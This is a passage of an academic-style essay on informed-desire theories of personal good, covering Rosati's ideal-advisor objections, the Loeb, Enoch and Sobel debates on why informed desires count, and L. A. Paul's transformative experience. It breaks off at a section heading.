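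A defender of full information can use Sarch's case against internalism to reject the main premise of Rosati's first argument. But the fit with internalism was also the main attraction of desire theories. If a person's good needn't engage her, it's no longer obvious why anyone should consult her desires about it, informed or not.

A less drastic response keeps internalism but changes what it applies to. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, distinguishes the good that a person already has from the good that she could come to have. Something in her life that she is aware of can be good for her in itself now only if she responds positively to it or has some continuing positive engagement with it. If she isn't aware of it, it can be good for her in itself now only if she would respond positively were she aware of it. Hawkins's example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets neither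 pleasure nor happiness from writing and sees no value in it, so being a writer is not now good for her in itself. Maria is struggling through the excruciating first years of learning to write. Nothing about it appeals to her yet, but persevering is a good choice if she would thrive later.

On this view Greta's indifference shows very little, because what matters is how she would respond to close friendships once she was capable of having them. The best choice for her may be one that she can't yet recognise as good. This removes most of the force of Rosati's first argument, but it doesn't rescue full-information theories. Hawkins notes that someone might do what her informed self wants, persevere, and never come to see any value in what she gets. Hawkins's condition is also only necessary, not sufficient. If Greta would respond warmly to either life once she was living it, both lives meet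 the condition and we need something else to rank them.

### An advisor without a character

In a full-information theory the advisor does the ranking. Rosati's second argument holds that no advisor could rank two lives as different as Greta's, and it can be set out in six steps:

1. A fully informed advisor fully appreciates every life open to Greta, including what it is like to live it.
2. Fully appreciating some of these lives requires the character that goes with them, and the characters may be opposites.
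3. The advisor must therefore be able to take on opposite characters.
4. Anyone who can do this has no settled character of her own.
5. Only someone with a settled character can prefer one such life to another from an independent standpoint.
6. The advisor therefore has no preference between the lives, and a theory that defines Greta's good by that preference gives no answer.

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows why it is difficult for a defender to avoid these problems by choosing a sensible character for the advisor at the outset. A theorist who already corrects for false beliefs and missing experience has similar reasons to correct for personality, because a person may be too shy to enjoy being a comedian or too impatient to appreciate being a parent. Each correction resembles the one before it, so it's hard to say where to stop.

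The last correction differs from the first because a belief is correct if it is true, but there is no similarly neutral test for a personality trait. Noggle remarks that if he became more spiritual he might want a life of asceticism and meditation, and if he became more worldly he might leave philosophy for an M.B.A. To call either trait the right one, the theory would already need an account of what enriches a life. So the advisor has to consider the options from the standpoint of every personality the person could develop. Noggle adds that critics, especially Rosati, did much to create this extraordinary figure, and a defender is free to stop at an earlier correction. But Greta is choosing between traits, and a defender who doesn't correct for them can only judge her choice by the traits she happens to have.

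The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which looks false as a general claim about people. A good novelist can write a tender character and a callous one, understand both, and still know which she would rather be. Rosati's defender can answer that the novelist's understanding is incomplete, because she imagines callousness without being callous, and the first step requires full appreciation. That is a fair answer, but it makes the first step harder to accept. If full appreciation means sharing every response that a person in that life would have, it's plausible that the advisor has no character of her own left, but less plausible that anyone needs so much to judge a life. If it means only an accurate understanding, the novelist may have enough of it, and she has kept her character.

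Suppose the demanding sense is the right one. The advisor can't be both sympathetic and obtuse at once, because nobody can feel a friend's hurt and be oblivious to it at the same moment. She could alternate between the two characters, but then she would presumably prefer whichever she had at the time. Or she could take on each character and then return to a fixed one to compare them. She would then have a definite preference, but it would depend on which character she returned to. If it were Greta's present character, she might remember the close friendships in perfect detail and still find them tiresome. If it were a sympathetic one, she would remember Greta's peace of mind and think mostly of the people it had hurt.

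There is a case for giving the advisor a sympathetic home character. Sympathy is partly a way of understanding other people, including obtuse ones, and obtuseness offers no such help, so we might expect a sympathetic advisor to describe both lives more accurately. But the untroubled quality of Greta's evenings is what such an advisor would find hardest to feel from the inside. And the advisor's wider understanding doesn't explain why Greta should want the life the advisor wants.

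Noggle considers a defence that does not require the advisor to have a single character. The advisor could be a figure of speech for all the preferences that the person would have, fully informed, under each psychology she might develop. The strongest of these preferences would determine her good. This avoids the fourth step, since nobody has to occupy every character. But it requires a common scale for the preferences of very different possible Gretas, and it favours the passionate ones. The preferences of a Greta who is a zealot for candour would outweigh those of a Greta who is quietly content with her friends. Noggle himself objects that these imaginary people are still quite unlike the person whose good is in question. He quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who says he might reasonably reply "So what?" to the ideal observer's evaluation.

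Norlin judges that Rosati doesn't show that an ideal advisor is impossible. He says she can only insist that attempts to imagine one lead to vexing problems. This is fair, and the example of the novelist gives some reason to doubt that such an advisor is impossible. But a defender of the theory also has to explain why the advisor would want one thing and not another, and that seems to depend mostly on the choice of a home character.

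### Whether the advisor must still be Greta

Both arguments encourage the objection that the advisor would no longer be Greta. This objection combines three questions, about numerical identity, character and authority, which have different answers.

Numerical identity makes Greta at sixty the same individual as Greta at twenty, however much she has changed. *What makes me the person I am* contrasts numerical identity with qualitative identity, which consists of the properties a person would have to mention in a full answer to the question "Who am I?" Greta might mention her frankness. If she lost it, she would answer differently, but she would presumably still be the same individual. Some philosophers think numerical identity itself depends on psychological continuity, and they may doubt that it would survive the changes needed to make an advisor. But resolving that dispute wouldn't determine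 whether the advisor's wishes have any authority over Greta.

If a cult indoctrinated Greta, she would still be the same individual, but Greta as she is now could reasonably ignore the opinions she would then hold. Greta after four glasses of wine has much the same character as usual, but she isn't worth consulting either. However, Greta might have an older sister with a very different temperament whose judgement she trusts more than her own. So being the same individual isn't sufficient for authority, and the example of the sister suggests that it may not be necessary.

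Two-tier internalism may also suggest that the informed self needn't be the same person as the original, only someone whose authority the original could accept. It describes the person in the idealised conditions as Greta, but that description doesn't give her wishes any authority. They have authority only if Greta cares about them when she is in ordinary optimal conditions.

That conclusion is incomplete. Greta trusts the sister because the sister is good at seeing what would be good for Greta. This is a sound reason to trust an estimate of Greta's good, but it can't support a definition of her good in terms of an advisor's wishes. Greta needs another reason to accept those wishes, and the most natural one is that the advisor cares about the same things she does and merely knows more about them. Continuity of character matters after all because it gives Greta that reason.

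Noggle proposes to build on this connection. He distinguishes the central concerns that make up a person's identity from more peripheral ones, and hopes in this way to correct mistaken desires without turning the advisor into an observer with every possible personality. If Greta's central concerns are her painting and her daughter, and her bluntness is only a habit, her advisor could become sympathetic and still keep Greta's identity. Many ordinary choices are probably like this. But suppose her bluntness is central, and Greta regards it as the most honest thing about her. An advisor who keeps it won't fully appreciate the sympathetic life, and one who gives it up loses part of what gave Greta reason to care about her advice. The distinction is therefore least useful for choices about what kind of person to be, such as the one in Rosati's example.

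### Knowing only what she can know

Norlin thinks that Rosati's arguments apply to only one kind of informed-desire view. He suggests that informed-desire views in general treat goodness somewhat as a standard account treats colour. A thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions, and a thing is good for Greta if it would look good to her under conditions that include being well informed. Rosati argues against the versions that require Greta to know everything about her options. Norlin thinks that Rosati might accept a version that required Greta to know only everything she is capable of knowing, or something like it. He notes that Rosati's own talk of ordinary optimal conditions belongs to the same family of ideas.

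He seems right about how far the arguments apply, since they don't count against an advisor who has merely looked up the film times. He was probably too hopeful about Rosati. In a later reply to the philosopher Jan Narveson, she says there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare, although she describes her earlier work as directed against "certain" such theories.

Norlin also suspects that people confuse the amount of information with the generality of the standpoint. They associate limited information with a personal point of view, and full information with one from which everything looks the same to everyone. He thinks the two are independent, so an advisor could know everything and still judge from one person's point of view. The argument about opposite characters puts this in doubt, because the two are independent only if Greta's point of view can survive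 the learning.

A theory with a more modest requirement needs a definition of "capable of knowing". As she is now, Greta can know that her friends wince and that two of them have stopped calling, but not how her remarks feel to them. An advisor with the same limits would have a settled character and give advice that Greta can understand. The advisor would probably tell her to carry on much as before but say a little less at dinner, since the obtuseness they share would hide much of the evidence against this advice.

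Suppose instead that the requirement covers whatever Greta could learn through six months of practice at listening. The advisor has then done that practice and changed a little. She can't compare two complete lives, but she can tell Greta whether the next six months would be worth it, with both the old habit and the new one fresh in her memory. She is also similar enough to Greta that Greta would care what she thinks. This may be the most promising kind of advisor for a choice like Greta's. The remaining risk is that a series of such steps, each acceptable to Greta when she takes it, could end in a life she would have refused at the start. A different first step might have led her to approve of another life just as sincerely.

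## Are informed desires better desires? Loeb's lifeguard, Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

Learning what another life is like might change Greta so much that she would have no reason to accept the result, but most learning is nothing like that. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Don Loeb (1995) gives three examples in which information plainly helps. One person wants a drink without knowing that it is poisoned, another mistakes the defence attorney for the accused, and a philosopher would rather be a lifeguard until he learns what lifeguards are paid.

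Like the glass of bleach, the poisoned drink involves only a mistake about means. The attorney is a slightly different case. Suppose someone mistakes him for the accused and wants him punished. Her desire may be strong, and it is about one particular man, but she has it only because she thinks he committed the crime. When she learns that he is the lawyer, she wants somebody else punished instead, and she keeps her underlying wish that whoever committed the crime should answer for it.

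Learning about the pay may or may not have removed the philosopher's intrinsic desire to be a lifeguard. One test is to imagine that a rich aunt offers to make up the difference in salary. If he would then resign from his current job, he still wants the life for its own sake, and the pay mattered only because he needs money for other things. If the offer doesn't tempt him, the information has removed an intrinsic desire. Perhaps he had pictured the whole beach looking up to him, and he learned from the pay how little other people value the job.

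Even then, he judges the job by concerns he had before he saw the advertisement, and he would presumably thank whoever told him. In all three cases the learner knows more but still cares about much the same things, so she or he would accept the correction.

### Two intuitions about a person's good

Loeb thinks two intuitions lie behind full-information theories. The motivational intuition is that a person's good is linked to her motives. The epistemic intuition is that informed motives are better than uninformed ones. He argues that no theory satisfies both.

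His three examples hide the conflict between the two intuitions because the information changes the learner's motives so little. The conflict appears when we apply the intuitions to theories. A theory based on a person's actual motives has the closest possible link to her, but in its simplest form it recommends the poisoned drink. A full-information theory satisfies the epistemic intuition, but it bases its verdicts on motives she may not recognise as hers. A theorist could give her only some of the facts, but however many he gives, the epistemic intuition favours giving her a little more, and the motivational intuition counts against any further change in what she cares about.

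This is convincing if a theory must fully satisfy each intuition, but less so if the intuitions are considerations to balance. A tent can be both light and roomy without being the lightest or the roomiest in the shop. The theorist would still have to explain why the balance falls where it does, and neither intuition provides that explanation.

Loeb also points out how long full learning would take. The drinker can read a label in a second, but a person who had to live a thousand possible lives of eighty years each would need 80,000 years. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy wouldn't be quick either. Anyone who spends that long on anything will probably change for reasons unrelated to the facts she learns. The theorist can stipulate that the learning takes no time, which removes the fatigue but also one reason for trusting the result. People trust informed wants partly because they know what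 it's like to look into something and change their minds, but nobody knows what it's like to learn everything at once.

Brandt counted only available information, which he tied to the science of the person's day. An invented case illustrates a difficulty that Loeb also raises for this standard. A villager in 1800 loves the water from a well contaminated with typhoid. No scientist of the time can tell her how typhoid spreads, so by this standard the water is good for her. It becomes bad for her great-grandchildren once scientists make the discovery, although the well was just as dangerous in 1800. The standard describes what it is reasonable for her to want, which Rawls was right to distinguish from her real good.

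### Why improve a watch?

The epistemic intuition also doesn't explain how information improves desires. An informed belief is better than an uninformed one because it's more likely to be true, but desires aren't true or false. In *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) argues that most defenders of informed desires have no good answer to this problem.

Enoch compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time can make her watch more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, Enoch writes in a passage that Sobel quotes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". A flat battery wouldn't be a defect, because the watch would still be right after it stopped.

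In another passage, which appears in *Against utilitarianism*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Enoch distinguishes two ways motives might be connected with reasons. Motives might track truths about reasons that hold independently of them, or they might be what makes claims about reasons true. Enoch observes that philosophers who appeal to idealised responses typically take the second view. This creates a dilemma for theories of well-being. If desires track what is good for a person, a theorist has good reason to improve them but can't claim that they make things good for her. If desires do make things good for her, the theorist can't justify improving them in the way people justify repairing a watch.

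Railton can accept the first option, since for him the wishes of Lonnie-Plus only reveal what is good for Lonnie. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli distinguishes theories like his own from an evidential account of welfare, on which preferences are evidence of what is good for people. Someone who holds this account can give the same reason for informing a preference as for charging a watch's battery, but she then needs a separate theory of what is good for people.

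Enoch considers other reasons for idealising desires, which Sobel reviews. One is that informed desires give the right verdicts in more cases than actual desires do. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but replies that many theories, some of them very contrived, could be made to fit the verdicts, so an attractive theory needs something more. Another reason, from David Lewis, is that people already try to imagine something more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch answers that they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover.

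Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't damage theories that call ordinary thinking about value confused and offer a replacement for it. In the replacement, informed desires serve the purpose that people had expected independent values to serve. As Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so the argument may apply to fewer theories than it first seems to.

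Enoch and several other critics also suspect that philosophers chose informed desires, perhaps without realising it, to get answers they already believed. Sobel finds this surprising, because a common complaint about full-information theories is that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. Someone trying to rig the results would hardly choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

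That is a good point about the finished theory, but the way people argue for it gives Enoch some support. Noggle describes Cathy, who would love having a cat but doesn't want one because she falsely believes she is allergic. Dave is an unhappy loner who would be much happier with a cat but has never thought of getting one. A third person believes his cultured friends when they say opera would enrich his life, but he has no desire to go because he has never experienced any. The theorist judges that each of them is missing out and adds a condition to the theory to get that verdict. He first rules out false beliefs, then requires full information, and then requires experience as well. We would expect him to proceed this way if he already had views about what was good for Cathy and Dave. People can discover a sound principle one case at a time, but somebody still has to state the principle.

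Zhuang (2025) reaches what he calls a moderate conclusion, that the current version of the full-information analysis can't explain the link between empirical facts and normative facts, which concern what is good or what there is reason to do.

### A fair tasting

Sobel thinks the principle has been obvious all along, and he illustrates it with a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and check that she is about equally hungry for each. They might vary the order, so that the toothpaste she used that morning doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards a result. They can do all this without a view about which flavour is or ought to be her favourite.

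These precautions help to get an independent fact right, but the fact is about what each flavour tastes like to her, not about which is best. Once she has tasted the pistachio properly, her preferring it can be what makes it her favourite. A desire includes an idea of its object as well as an attraction to it, and the idea can be accurate or inaccurate even if the attraction can't. A theorist can therefore have a reason to correct the idea while still holding that the attraction makes the thing good. The comparison with Enoch's watch leaves this possibility out, because a watch has a reading but nothing like an attraction.

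Sobel adds an argument about what it is to want something. If getting a thing benefits a person because she wants it, it matters whether she really wants that thing. Suppose her desire would vanish if she saw accurately what the thing was like. Then, in one sense, she wanted the thing as she falsely imagined it. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, for example, has in mind a happy marriage to a man rather like him. Sobel accepts that in the ordinary sense she does want to marry the real man. But he claims that informed desires respond to what their objects are actually like, and so are more genuinely desires for those objects. This makes them better as desires, whether or not they match anyone's views about well-being.

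This answers Enoch's challenge well for desires that information removes, but less completely for desires that information creates. Before Sobel tastes pineapple, he has no desire for it that could be more or less genuine. The desire he would have after tasting it would be for pineapple as it really is, but that alone doesn't show why a desire he doesn't have should count today.

To fill this gap, Sobel argues that goods of this sort needn't be alien to anyone. When a parent says "try it, you might like it", the reason she gives depends entirely on the child's own tastes. Travellers ask locals with similar tastes where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might be foreign to one's nature. Enoch had argued that a desire theory should naturally start from what a person actually wants, since only actual wants keep her good connected with her. Sobel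 replies that this would give authority even to wants she disowns. A smoker struggling to quit, for example, may feel more alienated from her craving than from a flavour she hasn't tried.

These replies are persuasive about food, where the person who enjoys the meal is the same in every important respect as the person who asked for directions. They don't show that she would be as comfortable with desires she could acquire only by becoming someone else.

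### How accurate the view has to be

If Sobel is right, a fact matters only if it gives the person a better idea of the option, so the informed self can ignore most of what there is to know. It also seems that no single mind has to hold every option, since a desire for the convent requires an accurate view only of the convent. Sobel mentions but sets aside a different rationale, in the spirit of David Hume, on which a person is more rational the more true beliefs she has, and informed desires are less arbitrary because reason has influenced them as far as it can. On that rationale every fact helps, even the number of bricks in the convent wall.

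In other respects Sobel's answer makes the problem of total information worse. The facts that remain are the hardest to supply, because they include what each option would be like from the inside, and the informed self can't easily do without some of them. Sobel justifies the procedure by its promise of a perfect forecast, in Sidgwick's phrase, and he accepts that a procedure loses this justification to the extent that it can't deliver one. If the justification were instead that informed desires are more reliable, a few missing facts would make a desire only a little less reliable. In a footnote he says that Velleman, Rosati, Loeb and he had all assumed that such a forecast was the purpose of the information. His defence against Enoch therefore leaves his own 1994 objection at least as serious as before, and arguably more so, since he has now given up the other reasons for wanting the information.

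The tasting also depends on the taster being able to start afresh, as she roughly can after a sip of water. The amnesia model is meant to do for lives what the water does for flavours, with the difficulties already described. But a flavour might seem bitter at first and permanently change the taster's palate, so that she comes to love it and finds everything sweet insipid. Her first impression and her later one are both accurate, because each captures what the ice cream is like for her at the time. The testers can't ask which palate is right without deciding in advance what she ought to like.

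Accuracy is therefore a good reason to correct a person's view of her options, but a full-information theory needs more than that. People who care about different things can want different things even when they see the options equally clearly. This isn't a problem between two people, because each has her own good. But when learning changes what one person cares about, we can't use accuracy to choose between the desires she has afterwards and those she would have had if she had somehow seen clearly without changing.

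### Asking for less information

A theorist who thinks this has too many drawbacks can correct desires less thoroughly, or not at all. Bernard Williams, whose theory concerns reasons for action, imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to pour from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. As Sobel reads him, Williams requires only that the person avoid false beliefs, and justifies this by saying that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being factually informed. Sobel has criticised that justification elsewhere, but it has the advantage of taking its standard from the person's own concerns. The justification may not cover much information, since a man can want to know what is in the bottle without wanting to find out what the priesthood would do to him.

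Removing false beliefs helps Cathy, who learns that she isn't allergic, but not Dave, whose trouble is that he has never thought about cats. It is also difficult to keep removing false beliefs separate from adding information. If the man with the bottle merely stops believing that it contains gin, he is still thirsty and doesn't know what the liquid is, so he may well take a sip. To get the right answer, the theorist has to tell him that it is petrol. That adds information, and it's then hard to see why Dave shouldn't be given information too.

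Lewis's requirement of a completely accurate imagination would help Dave, who could then imagine a cat asleep on his lap. It also closely fits Sobel's rationale, because it concerns what options are like, not how many facts a person knows. But on its own it leaves out facts that nobody can picture. A climber might imagine both the summit and the fall perfectly without knowing that one climber in fifty dies. Imagining a very different life that accurately may also be much like living it, as with the convent.

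#### Keeping to actual desires

Donald Hubin gives authority to the intrinsic desires a person actually has, not to hypothetical ones, and uses facts only to work out what would satisfy them. On this view, the ice-cream taster had always wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and she learned which one by tasting. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. Sobel grants that this makes an appeal to actual desires much more palatable, and that such an appeal might match our judgements about cases as well as an appeal to informed desires does.

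Hubin's view leaves him no way to say that an intrinsic desire is itself mistaken. If the philosopher stops wanting to be a lifeguard once he understands the job, Hubin has to say that the philosopher never wanted it for its own sake. That's believable in his case, but harder to believe of a woman who has wholeheartedly wanted for years to marry her sweetheart.

Enoch asks Hubin why intrinsic desires should count when others don't, and thinks this challenge is exactly analogous to the one he poses to theories of informed desire. Here Hubin seems to have a fairly easy answer. Someone who wants a thing only as a means already regards it as replaceable, so ignoring that desire when the means won't work takes away nothing she cared about.

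Noggle discusses a related strategy that Mark Murphy develops in his simple desire theory. Dave has no desire for a cat, but he wants companionship, which a cat would provide. The theorist can therefore say, without asking what Dave would want if he knew more, that a cat would make him better off. In general, getting something benefits a person if it is what she wants or is "tantamount" to it, for instance because it is an example of what she wants or reliably brings it about.

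Noggle objects that this only hides the hypothetical desire inside the word "satisfy". What a person wants depends on how she thinks of it. Someone who wants to see Venus, but doesn't know that it is the morning star, will be annoyed if a friend wakes her at dawn to look at the morning star. Wanting companionship isn't the same as wanting a cat. If the theorist says that something can satisfy a person's desires even though she doesn't literally want it, he has to say how far this can go. Jane has no desire to ski but would love it if she tried, so perhaps skiing satisfies her desire for fun. Perhaps opera together with a musical education satisfies someone's desire for good music. In the most extreme example, a man who wants a minor political career could have one by converting to an extreme racist ideology and rising through the Ku Klux Klan.

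The last example is less damaging than Noggle thinks. The theorist can agree that such a career would satisfy one of the man's desires, but point out that he presumably also wants to keep his friends and treat people decently. After his conversion he might no longer want those things, but the theorist can insist on judging by what he wants now. The same rule would count Jane's skiing, which she would enjoy as she is. It would exclude the opera if the person could enjoy it only after training that changed his tastes, unless he already wanted what the training would bring. The drawback is that the theory can't count a taste as a reason to acquire it, however much it would enrich the person's life.

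#### Protecting the self

Noggle thinks the demand for ever more correction of desires comes from a false comparison with belief. Truth is the same for everyone, so the ideal conditions for belief can harmlessly remove everything peculiar to the believer. But a person's good is peculiar to her, so idealizing her desires in the same way could remove whatever made that good hers.

This is why he allows only corrections that leave a person's central concerns intact, which he calls preserving her integrity. He imagines two possible future selves, a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. Either might be physically the same individual as he is, but he would feel disgust at becoming the neo-Nazi and couldn't accept that man's wants as a guide to his own good. He could, however, try skiing or learn that he isn't allergic to cats and still be recognisably himself.

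This may be the best available response to Loeb, because it explains where correction should stop. The motivational intuition determines which concerns must survive, and the epistemic intuition allows everything else to be corrected. But a person's central concerns can rest on factual mistakes. Noggle pictures a mind as a web, with religious, political, scientific and metaphysical convictions among the beliefs near its centre. He thinks that changing one of these might alter someone's thinking almost as radically as giving up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

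Suppose a man has spent thirty years preparing for the end of the world because a prophet told him the date. His belief is false, and almost everything he cares about depends on it. If correcting the belief would destroy his integrity, the theory rules out the correction, even though no other mistake has harmed him more. He might care about the truth even more than he cares about the prophecy, and then the correction would be consistent with his own concerns. But not everyone cares about the truth that much, and for those who don't, the theory would make large mistakes harder to correct than small ones.

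The theory's lack of guidance for choices like Greta's is deliberate. Noggle allows that someone who learned what an idealised version of himself would want might adopt those concerns. But Noggle sees this as a decision more about what person to be than about what makes life go well for the person someone already is.

Stéphane Lemaire defends actualism, the view that a person's good depends on the attitudes she actually has rather than those she would have in better conditions. Actualism satisfies the motivational intuition more fully than any of the other proposals. It needn't imply that the poisoned drink is good for the drinker, because her wish to stay alive is as actual as her thirst and presumably much stronger. But it has difficulty with people who want too little. Suppose that Dave has been alone for so long that he has stopped wanting company. A stray cat would win him over within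 a week, and after that he would hate to lose it. An actualist can say that the cat is good for Dave once he has grown fond of it. But if none of the attitudes he has today favours having a cat, she can't say that he is missing anything now.

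## Choosing to become someone else: Paul's vampire and the prospective parent

Dave could feed the stray cat for a week to find out whether he wants it, but some choices don't allow a trial. L. A. Paul opens her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) with an imaginary offer to become a vampire. The bite is painless, and the change is permanent. The person's friends have all accepted, and they tell her that it's wonderful, that they would never go back, and that no human could understand what it's like. Paul thinks prospective parents are in much the same position.

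Nadia, a hypothetical thirty-four-year-old, has the money and the health to have a child, so her decision depends mostly on what she wants her life to be like. In *Choosing the self we want to be*, Paul calls this kind of decision a paradigmatic big one, because the stakes are high and nobody can undo a child's existence.

### Two kinds of change

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she couldn't have learned this without having the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting Vegemite. It also cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist in a black-and-white room who has read everything about colour but still doesn't know what it is like to see red.

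An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences, her goals or the way she goes about her life. A person can sometimes foresee such a change. Cheragh, a character invented by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, knows that writing her novel will raise her literary standards, and that the novel won't meet the new ones. Trying Vegemite for the first time teaches people what it tastes like but doesn't change their ambitions. Paul reserves "transformative experience" for experiences that both teach a person what something is like and change her personally.

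Each kind of change causes a different problem for expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. On this account, a person considers every outcome that an option might have, multiplies its value to her by its probability given that option, and adds up the results:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

If Nadia thinks a new job has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 8 to her and a 30 per cent chance of being worth 2, its expected utility is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. She should take it if staying where she is would be worth less than that.

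When the outcome is parenthood, epistemic transformation takes away the 8 and the 2. According to Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, Paul argues that part of an outcome's value, its subjective value, depends on what it is like to live it. Paul thinks people find this value by imagining themselves in the outcome, which they can't do for a kind of experience they have never had. Nadia can still list the lost sleep, the cost and her mother's delight. Suppose these come to −10. If the subjective value of being a parent could be anywhere from −50 to +50, she can't tell from the list whether the total is above zero.

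An obvious reply is that she should spread her probabilities over that range and treat the choice as an ordinary, if very uncertain, gamble. Villiger reports that several critics say this, and he identifies three assumptions that Paul needs in order to resist it: utilities are real mental states that people consult when they deliberate, what it is like to live an outcome matters a great deal to the choice, and the chooser must discover what it is like by simulating the outcome in her own mind.

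The first assumption is fairly plausible. Without it, Nadia could resolve to have a child if it rains on her birthday, and her choice would count as rational as long as it happened to maximise expected utility. Most people would want her to reason better than that. The third assumption is much more doubtful, and most of Paul's critics attack it.

Personal transformation would be a problem even if Nadia had all the numbers. Pettigrew struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. In the preface to *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) says he values time with his friends and would have less of it as a parent. But he has watched some of his friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with their friends. He might change in the same way. He would then have different utility functions before and after adopting, but the formula uses only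 one.

The change might even be large enough to undermine the appeal to self-interest. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. The encyclopedia reports a similar argument about Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God for the sake of infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else in the sense that matters to self-interest, that other person would get the happiness. But few parents think of their childless selves as dead, so this worry probably applies to fewer choices than the other two.

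### A decision without an informed self

Sobel and Rosati doubted that anyone could occupy the informed standpoint that full-information theories rely on. Paul's argument doesn't depend on whether they are right. Even if there is a definite fact about what a fully informed Nadia would want for her, the actual Nadia has to decide this year and can't consult that other self.

A defender of the theory may reply, following Rawls, that a definition of Nadia's good was never meant to be a method for finding it. This reply protects the definition, but Rawls could assume that someone with poor evidence can still do her best with what she has. Paul doubts that Nadia can do even that, if that means imagining the life and seeing how much she likes it.

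Suppose an ideal advisor could write to Nadia and recommend that she have a child. Villiger reports that, for Paul, a choice would not be authentic even if the chooser miraculously knew the value of the outcome without having simulated it. The letter therefore wouldn't help Nadia choose authentically, however reliable the advisor. Unlike Greta, Nadia might be delighted by the advice, but Paul would still object that she hadn't reached it from her own point of view. That seems a lot to require for authenticity, since people who take a friend's word about a city or a job don't usually think they have stopped choosing for themselves.

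Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such decisions some thirty years before Paul's book. In the essay *Opting*, she argued that the prevailing theory of decision holds mainly for medium-sized decisions. She returned to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2006), where she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for ordinary objects but not for very small or very large ones. Picking one of several identical tins of soup is too small a decision for the theory, because there is no reason to prefer any of them. Big decisions, at the other extreme, change the core of the person who makes them, and she makes them knowing that she cannot go back.

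Ullmann-Margalit calls this "opting" and contrasts it with converting and drifting. Saul converts on the road to Damascus without first weighing his options. A couple drift when they have coffee, then dinner, and thirty years later can't imagine life apart. No single step was a big decision, but the resulting change was as large as any. Most people probably change by drifting, and when they do, there is no point at which they could have applied the formula.

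Ullmann-Margalit thinks big decisions are difficult because they transform the person who makes them. The old self and the new one have different standards, and she sees no neutral basis for preferring either. Paul adds that the old self doesn't know what the new one's life would be like.

### Asking people who already know

In a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says that someone who has never had a child can't rationally decide to have one by imagining what having her child would be like and assigning values on that basis. Paul doesn't conclude that nobody can make this decision rationally, so other methods are worth trying.

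Some critics say that Nadia knows more than Paul allows. She may have helped to bring up a much younger brother or looked after a friend's baby, and anyone who has been a graduate student knows about being short of sleep and money. Paul replies to the brother case that if the earlier experience was similar enough, it had already transformed her, so having a first child would not. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis less alarming, because parenthood is then epistemically transformative for some people and not for others, and it is unclear how many prospective parents are in the vampire's position.

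Other critics point out that Nadia could know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, which nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that someone who looks for this reason isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience is like, and isn't assigning the value herself. Both points are true, but they show only that Nadia can't choose in the way Paul thinks she should, not that choosing on testimony would be irrational.

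The more practical worry is that parents, unlike the people who look in the box, give mixed reports. Sarah Moss argues that statistics may not give Nadia knowledge even of the probabilities, because she may belong to a group for which they are different. In Moss's example, half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. To complete the figures, suppose that a fifth decline one. Then 60 per cent of the others must call it miraculous, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50. If Nadia has firmly decided against an epidural, she should use the 10 per cent figure. If she thinks she has the same chance of declining as everyone else, she should still use 50 per cent. Moss may be right that this isn't knowledge, but Nadia needs only degrees of confidence to apply expected utility theory.

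Villiger also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is a problem for Paul if imagination is supposed to fail especially in these cases. But Nadia could correctly predict that she will feel happy as a mother and still not know how much weight to give a happiness that depends on her new values. Testimony from parents doesn't settle this either, because they report after the change, as do patients looking back on an illness.

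### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that Nadia can choose for the sake of discovery. She can ask whether she wants to find out what it is like to be a parent, however it turns out. She knows whether she is curious, so she can decide without the missing value.

Villiger reports that the proposal to choose out of curiosity about the new experience was poorly received, for three reasons. Paul had argued that an unknown subjective value could outweigh everything Nadia knows about parenthood, and it could outweigh her curiosity too. It's also unclear what kind of value discovery has. If it lies in how the new experience feels, Nadia can't know it in advance. If it lies in having a broader range of experience, it is one of the considerations that Paul thought insufficient. Finally, curiosity can't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as the convent and the army,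 because both would reveal something new.

Curiosity would also justify too many choices. Losing a leg would teach Nadia something she can't learn any other way, but she has no reason to arrange it. Decision theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers expected utility, but those proofs assume that the learner's values stay fixed. The proposal seems best suited to someone who has already concluded that parenthood would probably go well enough and wants a reason to stop hesitating.

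### Counting the votes of past, present and future selves

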